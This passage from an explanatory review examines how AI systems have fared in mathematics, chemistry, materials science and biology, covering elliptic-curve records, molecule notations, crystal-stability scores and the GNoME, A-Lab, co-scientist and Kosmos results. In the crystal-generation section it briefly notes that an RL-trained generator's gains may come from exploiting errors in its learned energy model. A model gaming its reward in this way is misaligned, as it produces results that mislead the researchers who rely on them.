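It is less clear how varied the *methods* were. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics, and Sauer had already used it in unexpected places. The model could therefore apply a specialised technique in distant areas, which is a valuable kind of breadth, but the technique itself was Sauer's.

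Searches for elliptic curves relied even more clearly on an existing technique. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to a certain kind of cubic equation, and its *rank* is the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite number. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily high. The last human improvement to the record had taken 18 years, according to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*. Claude then found curves of rank at least 30 and 31. It beat the old record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve*. In October, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li found a curve of rank at least 32 (theHigherGeometer, 2026).

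Checking such a record is easy. Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard's *curve #302* gives the equation and 31 points. A computer can check that each point satisfies the equation, then use all the points to calculate a single number that is zero only if some of them are redundant. Finding the curve is the hard part, and Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) reports that the AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The searches made further progress with it much faster than people had, but they did not find a new approach.

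All these counts measure coverage of questions that people had already written down. Like pass@k, they also don't increase when a model finds a second proof of the same theorem, though a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true might value the second proof more than the first.

### Does strong checking remove the trade-off?

The record is good evidence that a reliable check removes most of the conflict between breadth and validity. Lean gives a model correct feedback that valid examples alone cannot provide, so developers can widen the search until the next discovery is no longer worth the computing it takes.

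A checker can remove errors, but it cannot propose anything. OpenAI published no result for more than 90% of the problems it posed in October. When proofs are this easy to check, the range of proofs the generator can reach limits coverage, so the dispute over whether reinforcement learning extends that range matters a great deal here.

Critics say that easy checking also changes which questions get attention. In September 2026, Tao published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using these problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 summarises the mechanism in *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026). A famous problem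 is a landmark because solving it has usually required a new idea, which mathematicians then discuss, simplify and teach. If companies produce true-or-false verdicts faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems stops being a good measure of new ideas.

The same pull toward checkable questions may affect AI more widely. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards would help produce such a gap, because developers can use it only where answers can be checked by a rule. Models then improve most on checkable questions, which gives researchers more reason to ask such questions.

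Some of this selection is deliberate. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes open problems designed so that a purpose-built program can check any proposed solution. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) writes that anyone can now attack a published problem by pasting it into a chatbot, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two, and that a list of open problems makes its field a target.

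Choosing a good definition is much harder to turn into a target. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives the example of Bessis's second-best theorem, which takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. The preliminaries are easier still. Much of the achievement was in setting up the problem, which a proof checker does not assess.

The low share of counterexamples is limited evidence against a strong pull towards whatever is easiest to check, because Lean makes ordinary proofs checkable too. The critics mainly worry about a shift from open-ended work to precisely stated problems, and a list of only precisely stated problems cannot show such a shift. Detecting it would require tracking how mathematicians divide their time between solving problems and developing theories, before and after they adopt AI.

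Other mathematicians doubt that solving problems quickly has to mean understanding them less. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that standards of understanding have changed before. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. An AI's proof may also take many people to interpret, and Nguyen does not think this is necessarily a fault. Aaronson expects in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 results could do many new things with them, and he sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the work.

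Both replies depend on people having time to read the proofs. That time was already the bottleneck in the Erdős campaign, with only 212 responses to sort.

One group has tried to use AI directly to improve understanding. Students at the California Institute of Technology had planned a "Mathathon" in which 100 teams would use AI to solve open problems. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the organisers and some critics agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead, Quanta Magazine reports. One of the students began collecting proofs that are long and hard to follow, including one of more than 250 pages. Lean could confirm that a shorter proof is correct, but only readers can judge whether it is easier to understand. Under the new plan, teams get 40 hours to work on the problems, and some then get two months to revise and write up their results with mentors.

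## The record in chemistry, materials and biology, where checks are expensive

Researchers have to make and measure a predicted crystal or drug to learn whether the crystal exists or the drug works, because no proof checker can establish this. They first screen most proposals with cheaper tests, such as a computed energy or a rule about how many bonds an atom can form, so the record in these fields depends heavily on what those tests miss.

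### Molecules written as text

Chemists often write a molecule as a line of text in a notation called SMILES, which a language model can learn to generate. Ethanol, for example, is `CCO`. Some strings don't describe a possible molecule. *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedding Strings (SELFIES) library* (2023) gives two examples: `C(CC` has a bracket that never closes, and `CO=C` gives an oxygen atom three bonds.

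Developers usually report three scores. Validity is the share of strings that software can read as a molecule, uniqueness is the share of valid molecules that are not repeats, and novelty is the share absent from the training data. A molecule can be valid in this sense and still be useless or impossible to make.

Every string in the SELFIES notation yields a valid molecule, because the decoder limits the number of bonds on each atom. Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, tested whether this guarantee helps by training models on the same molecules in SELFIES and in SMILES. On average, 90.2% of the SMILES models' output was valid. After Skinnider discarded the invalid strings, the remaining new molecules matched the chemistry of the training set better than those from the SELFIES models. The result held for two databases, two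 model architectures and training sets of different sizes.

The two notations differ in other ways too, so Skinnider ran a second test that changed only the bond limits. It re-decoded strings that the SELFIES models had already written, first allowing carbon five bonds and then removing all limits. Software then discarded the impossible molecules. Loosening the limits brought the remaining molecules closer to the training set each time.

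The model gave most invalid strings a low probability, so discarding them removes many of its worst outputs. The SELFIES decoder instead turns such outputs into different molecules, which have too few aromatic rings, such as benzene, and too many rings of other kinds. An aromatic ring needs an exact pattern of bonds, so a repair that removes one bond probably destroys it.

Forcing every string to be valid also reduced breadth. The GDB-13 database lists about 975 million possible drug-like molecules with up to 13 atoms, not counting hydrogen. Skinnider trained models on 100,000 of them and drew 100 million strings from each model. The SELFIES models produced more valid molecules, but many were outside the database, and the SMILES models covered more of it. Discarding the invalid strings took little computing time, since one processor can check a million strings in about 7.5 minutes.

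Some later work tries to repair invalid strings instead of discarding them. Park, Song and Lee (2025), in *ChemFixer*, trained a second model on pairs of faulty and corrected strings. They report that its repairs raised validity while keeping the molecules' properties close to those of the original output. In a task with data on only about 2,100 drugs, validity rose by more than 30%. A learned repair may therefore avoid the bias of a fixed rule. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* found that general-purpose language models also do worse with SELFIES than with SMILES, and it too proposes repairing faulty SMILES strings.

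Validity matters more when a system has only one attempt. In *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations*, a model predicted one missing piece of each test molecule. With DeepSMILES, a notation designed to avoid errors in brackets and rings, 54.2% of predictions were valid, compared with 43.5% for SMILES. The valid predictions were about equally similar to the right answer, averaging 0.66 for DeepSMILES and 0.67 for SMILES. If invalid predictions score zero, the averages are about 0.36 for DeepSMILES and 0.29 for SMILES.

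Skinnider's models produced valid strings nine times in ten, and trying again after a failure took almost no computing. *Representing Molecules with Algebraic Data Types* (2025) argues that a random search over raw strings would spend most of its computing on invalid ones, which is true of untrained search but not of these models.

### Stable, unique and new crystals

Researchers first check whether a

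 proposed crystal would break down into other compounds. They estimate this with density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation of a structure's energy. They compare the result with the *convex hull*, the lowest energy that any mixture of known compounds with the same overall composition can reach. A structure above the hull could release energy by separating into that mixture. Many studies still count it as stable if it is within 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom of the hull, because some compounds slightly above the hull exist.

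The standard score for a generator is the share of its outputs that are stable, unique and new. This score depends heavily on the definition of "stable". In *MatterGen*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023) ran DFT on 1,024 structures generated by Microsoft's model of the same name. Of these, 75% were within 0.1 eV per atom of a hull built from three databases, but only 3% were below it. *Topology-Stratified Materials Discovery with A Flow-Based Generative Model* (2026) notes that the score also depends on the energy model, the software that decides whether two structures match, and the database that defines "new". It therefore recommends reporting the three shares separately where possible.

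The score also depends on how many structures the generator produces. All of MatterGen's first 1,000 structures were unique, but only 86% of the first million were. For another generator, *CrystalGRW* (2025) reports that the share of structures that were both unique and new fell from 44.6% when it generated 1,000 to 36.9% when it generated 10,000.

In *DAMi*, Nazarov, Nakhodnov and colleagues (2026) measured how training changes this decline. They used reinforcement learning to reward MiAD, a crystal generator, for low energies, with a penalty β for moving away from the original model. The table gives the share of draws that were stable (here, below the hull), unique and new, with the number of crystals in brackets. Chemeleon2-GRPO is another generator trained by reinforcement learning.

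| | 2,000 draws | 10,000 draws | 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MiAD | 12.7% (253) | 11.1% (1,108) | 9.4% (9,360) |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.01) | 20.4% (407) | 10.1% (1,008) | 2.5% (2,540) |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | 17.2% (343) | 15.6% (1,555) | 10.3% (10,320) |
| Chemeleon2-GRPO | 19.1% (381) | 15.1% (1,505) | 7.7% (7,700) |

The model with the weak penalty finds the most crystals of the four at 2,000 draws and the fewest at 100,000, about a quarter as many as the untrained original. The formula for ideal training explains why. Under this reward, a crystal 0.05 eV per atom below the hull scores 0.17 more than one exactly on it. Training with β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of drawing the first crystal rather than the second by about 30 million, compared with 1.4 for β = 0.5.

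Nazarov and colleagues prefer the larger budgets because the bottleneck is usually checking candidates rather than generating them. But a laboratory that can make only 50 crystals would have enough candidates after 2,000 draws from any of these models. For that laboratory, the decline matters mainly because it suggests that the 50 may be variations on a few structures. CHGNet, a learned energy model, supplied both the reward and the final test of stability, so some of the gain may come from exploiting its errors.

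### A laboratory test of MatterGen

The 2025 *Nature* paper on MatterGen included a laboratory test. The team used the model to propose materials with a chosen stiffness, made one of them, TaCr₂O₆, and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target.

The compound may not have been new. In the proposed structure, tantalum and chromium atoms have separate, regular positions, but in the powder that the laboratory made, they shared positions at random. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, identifies this disordered form as a compound that chemists reported in 1972 and that was in MatterGen's training data. The 1972 formula has equal amounts of the two metals, whereas MatterGen's has twice as much chromium as tantalum, so whether the compound was new depends on whether a different ratio of the metals in the same structure counts as a new material.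 The measured stiffness is still evidence that the model can meet a design target, but one compound is not enough to estimate how often it does.

### GNoME's predictions

The same confusion between ordered and disordered crystals had already caused a larger dispute. In November 2023, Google DeepMind published predictions from GNoME, a system that proposes crystals and estimates their stability. DeepMind reported 2.2 million structures below the previous hull, listed 384,870 as stable, and described this as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". It also counted 736 structures that other laboratories had independently made.

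Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, examined the predictions as experimental chemists. They found "scant evidence for compounds that fulfill the trifecta of novelty, credibility, and utility". They picked ten entries at random from the stable list and found that each one matched a known compound with a closely related structure. Ten is a small sample, but if only three-quarters of the entries had such a match, all ten would have one only about 6% of the time.

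Many entries assign separate positions to elements that would mix in a real crystal. In DyHo₂Rh₉, for instance, dysprosium and holmium have separate positions, although the two metals are so alike that they would almost certainly share them. DFT calculations describe matter at absolute zero and leave out entropy, which favours mixing at furnace temperatures. Entries based on these calculations can therefore include many ordered versions of what is really one disordered compound.

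The whole database shows signs of this. An artificial ordering lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the four most common symmetry types on GNoME's stable list, which make up about 34% of its entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the main database of known inorganic crystals lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1% of entries there. Cheetham and Seshadri also counted 41,667 GNoME entries, or 11%, that contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium and plutonium, which makes most of them impractical as materials.

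A prediction can still have value when a related material is already known. Cheetham and Seshadri were impressed that the method could find new compositions within one complicated family of alloys, and they called the approach promising. Google DeepMind told the news site 404 Media in 2024 that it stood by all the paper's claims.

### The A-Lab and its correction

The A-Lab at Berkeley, a robotic laboratory that mixes powders, heats them and measures the products with X-rays, appeared to offer the missing check. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues chose targets from a database of computed materials and compared them with Google DeepMind's data. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) reports that the lab made 41 of 58 targets in 17 days.

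X-rays scattered by a powder produce a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. The A-Lab's software identified the compounds in each product by fitting expected patterns to the measured one. Nobody had measured patterns for the target compounds before, so the software calculated them from the computed structures. The choice of targets and the check therefore both relied on structures in which each atomic position is assigned to one element.

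In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They focused on the 36 syntheses the original paper classed as full successes, two of which had needed human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them.

| Problem | Syntheses affected, out of 36 |
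|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very poorly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The compound was already in the database of known crystals | 3 |

Five of the products, for example, were probably disordered compounds of lead and antimony that chemists had reported in 1985 and 1986. In three of the five, the metals scatter X-rays so similarly that X-ray measurements could hardly detect whether the metals were ordered. Leeman and colleagues argue that anyone claiming a new material must show that known ones cannot explain the data.

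Szymanski and colleagues responded in an *Author Correction*. They had refitted the patterns by hand, and the new analysis, which reviewers examined, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They removed one further compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected success rate is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. They also wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed the title to *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

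The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour, but there is still disagreement about what the A-Lab made. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target in an ordered or partly disordered form, so the most common problem in the table does not count as a failure. It also says that no fit was satisfactory without the target, whereas Leeman and colleagues thought half of the original fits were too poor to support any conclusion.

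The 63% thus measures how often a requested composition was made. Leeman and colleagues counted no materials new to science, and the corrected paper doesn't claim a different figure. An archive can still fill with rediscoveries when a check is fairly accurate about whether a composition was made, if nobody tests whether the material is new.

### From hypotheses to experiments in biology

Biology has even fewer cheap tests. Google's AI co-scientist uses several language-model agents to generate, debate, rank and refine biomedical hypotheses (King, 2026, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*). Gary Peltz's group at Stanford University used it to look for treatments for liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver (Guan et al., 2025, *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*).

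The group narrowed the search in advance by asking the system only about epigenetic changes, the chemical modifications that affect which genes are active. The system recommended three kinds of protein as targets, and the group tested existing drugs against them in lab-grown liver tissue. Drugs against two of the three reduced fibrosis.

Two successes out of three is promising, but the sample is too small to estimate the success rate well, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 99%. Nobody tested the ideas the system ranked lower, so the result can't show whether the ranking helped or how many good ideas were missed. This matters because expert ratings of untested ideas are a weak guide to how they turn out, and a model's ratings may be no better.

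The drugs' effect was not entirely new either. Steven O'Reilly, a biologist who was not involved in the study, told *New Scientist* in 2025 that the drugs were already well established as treatments for reducing fibrosis. Testing a known effect in a new kind of tissue is useful, but it adds less breadth than the hit rate suggests.

In another test, José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London asked the system how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA attaches itself to the tails of many different viruses, which matched a result the group had obtained but not yet published. However, the group had given the system their 2023 paper, which reported that this DNA takes tails from viruses. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the parts of the answer had already been published and the system had put them together.

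Putting them together was still a real step, because the group had earlier thought that the DNA could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell. But the test used one question whose answer the researchers knew, so it gives little evidence of how often a top-ranked hypothesis is wrong when nobody knows the answer.

### Auditing a system that writes research reports

Some systems analyse existing data instead of proposing experiments. Kosmos (Mitchener et al., 2025) spends up to 12 hours alternating between analysing a dataset and reading papers, then writes a report that cites code or a paper for each statement. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports.

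| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining several findings | 57.9% |
| All statements | 79.4% |

These percentages correspond to 47 of 55 analyses, 23 of 28 literature claims and 11 of 19 interpretations. With only 19 interpretations, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

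The overall figure of 79.4% is therefore misleading for a laboratory deciding what to do next. A reader can check an analysis by rerunning the code, and a literature claim by opening the paper. Checking an interpretation, such as a claim that one protein causes a change in another, often takes a new experiment. If a laboratory followed up every interpretation, about two in five of its experiments would test a wrong one, at the measured rate. That may still be a good rate for new hypotheses, but the audit measured only whether statements were accurate, not whether they were new or important.

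A language model's opinion is a poor substitute for an experiment. ChemCrow is a language model equipped with chemistry software. Its developers found, as Ding and colleagues report, that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when it judged its own work. Ding and colleagues also examined nine research systems that run a closed loop of proposing and testing. Seven only reran their experiments automatically, and one claimed a stronger check without outside confirmation. Only one had an externally validated check inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents.

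### Ways to stretch a checking budget

A *surrogate model* is a fast approximation of a slow check. CHGNet, for example, estimates energies that would take DFT much longer to calculate. A surrogate can be accurate on average and still lead to bad decisions. Riebesell (2025) notes that many surrogates learn to predict formation energy, the energy released when a compound forms from its elements, which does not directly show whether the compound is stable. If a surrogate is typically wrong by 0.05 eV per atom, the error is small compared with formation energies of around 2 eV, but it is enough to put many candidates on the wrong side of the hull when most of them lie within 0.05 eV of it. Riebesell recommends testing surrogates on new candidates from the search they will be used in, because these candidates differ from the training data.

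Laboratories can run quick checks first and save slower ones for the candidates that pass. Zeni and colleagues explored particular combinations of elements by using a surrogate to discard unpromising structures and then running DFT on the rest. For combinations of five elements, MatterGen found more structures on the hull from 10,240 samples than element substitution did from about 70,000 or random search from 600,000. For three or four elements, however, substitution in known crystals was at least as efficient. *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) proposes a stricter test of what generators add by checking whether swapping elements in a training crystal would have produced the same structure.

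A stable crystal may still be impossible to make, so *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) recommends a further filter that predicts whether a route to synthesis exists. One such model is trained with known crystals as positive examples and computed crystals that nobody has made as negative ones. Some of the negative examples may be easy to make but untried, so the filter could reject good candidates because they are unfamiliar. Losses also add up across filters. If three filters each keep 80% of the valid new candidates, and their errors are independent, 51% reach the laboratory.

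Another method is to choose a batch of candidates that differ from one another. Suppose a laboratory can run ten tests. The ten candidates that the surrogate ranks highest each have a 30% chance of success, but they are so similar that they all succeed or all fail. Ten candidates from unrelated families each have only a 20% chance. The top-ranked batch averages three successes and the varied batch two, but the top-ranked batch produces none 70% of the time, compared with 11% for the varied batch. The varied batch's successes are also different discoveries.

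Robots reduce the time and labour each test requires. King traces the modern self-driving laboratory, which chooses, runs and analyses its own experiments, to Eve, a robot for early-stage drug discovery. The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Only 30% produced their target, but the laboratory used the failures to choose later recipes. It recorded 88 reactions between pairs of substances and skipped recipes that would lead to a mixture already observed, which cut the number of possible experiments by up to 80% in some cases. For nine targets, its learning algorithm found a better recipe than those from the literature, and for six of these the earlier recipes had produced none of the target.

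The A-Lab's results also show the limits of filtering targets by computed stability before synthesis. All the targets were on or very near the hull, and within that range, computed stability had no clear relationship with whether the synthesis worked. Slow reactions contributed to 11 of the 17 clear failures. Grinding and reheating some samples by hand produced two of the compounds the robots had failed to make.

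Robots do little to reduce the work of interpreting results, and the problems with the A-Lab's claims arose in that work. Proving that a material is new can require purer samples and other kinds of measurement.

Published successes are hard to compare because many lack a denominator. GNoME's 736 independently made structures are about 0.2% of its stable list, but this is not a success rate because nobody tried to make most of the others. The co-scientist's results on liver fibrosis also lack a denominator because they cover only a shortlist. The A-Lab reported its failed targets and recipes as well as its successes. It published its X-ray patterns only as images, so Leeman and colleagues had to trace the curves with software before checking the claims.
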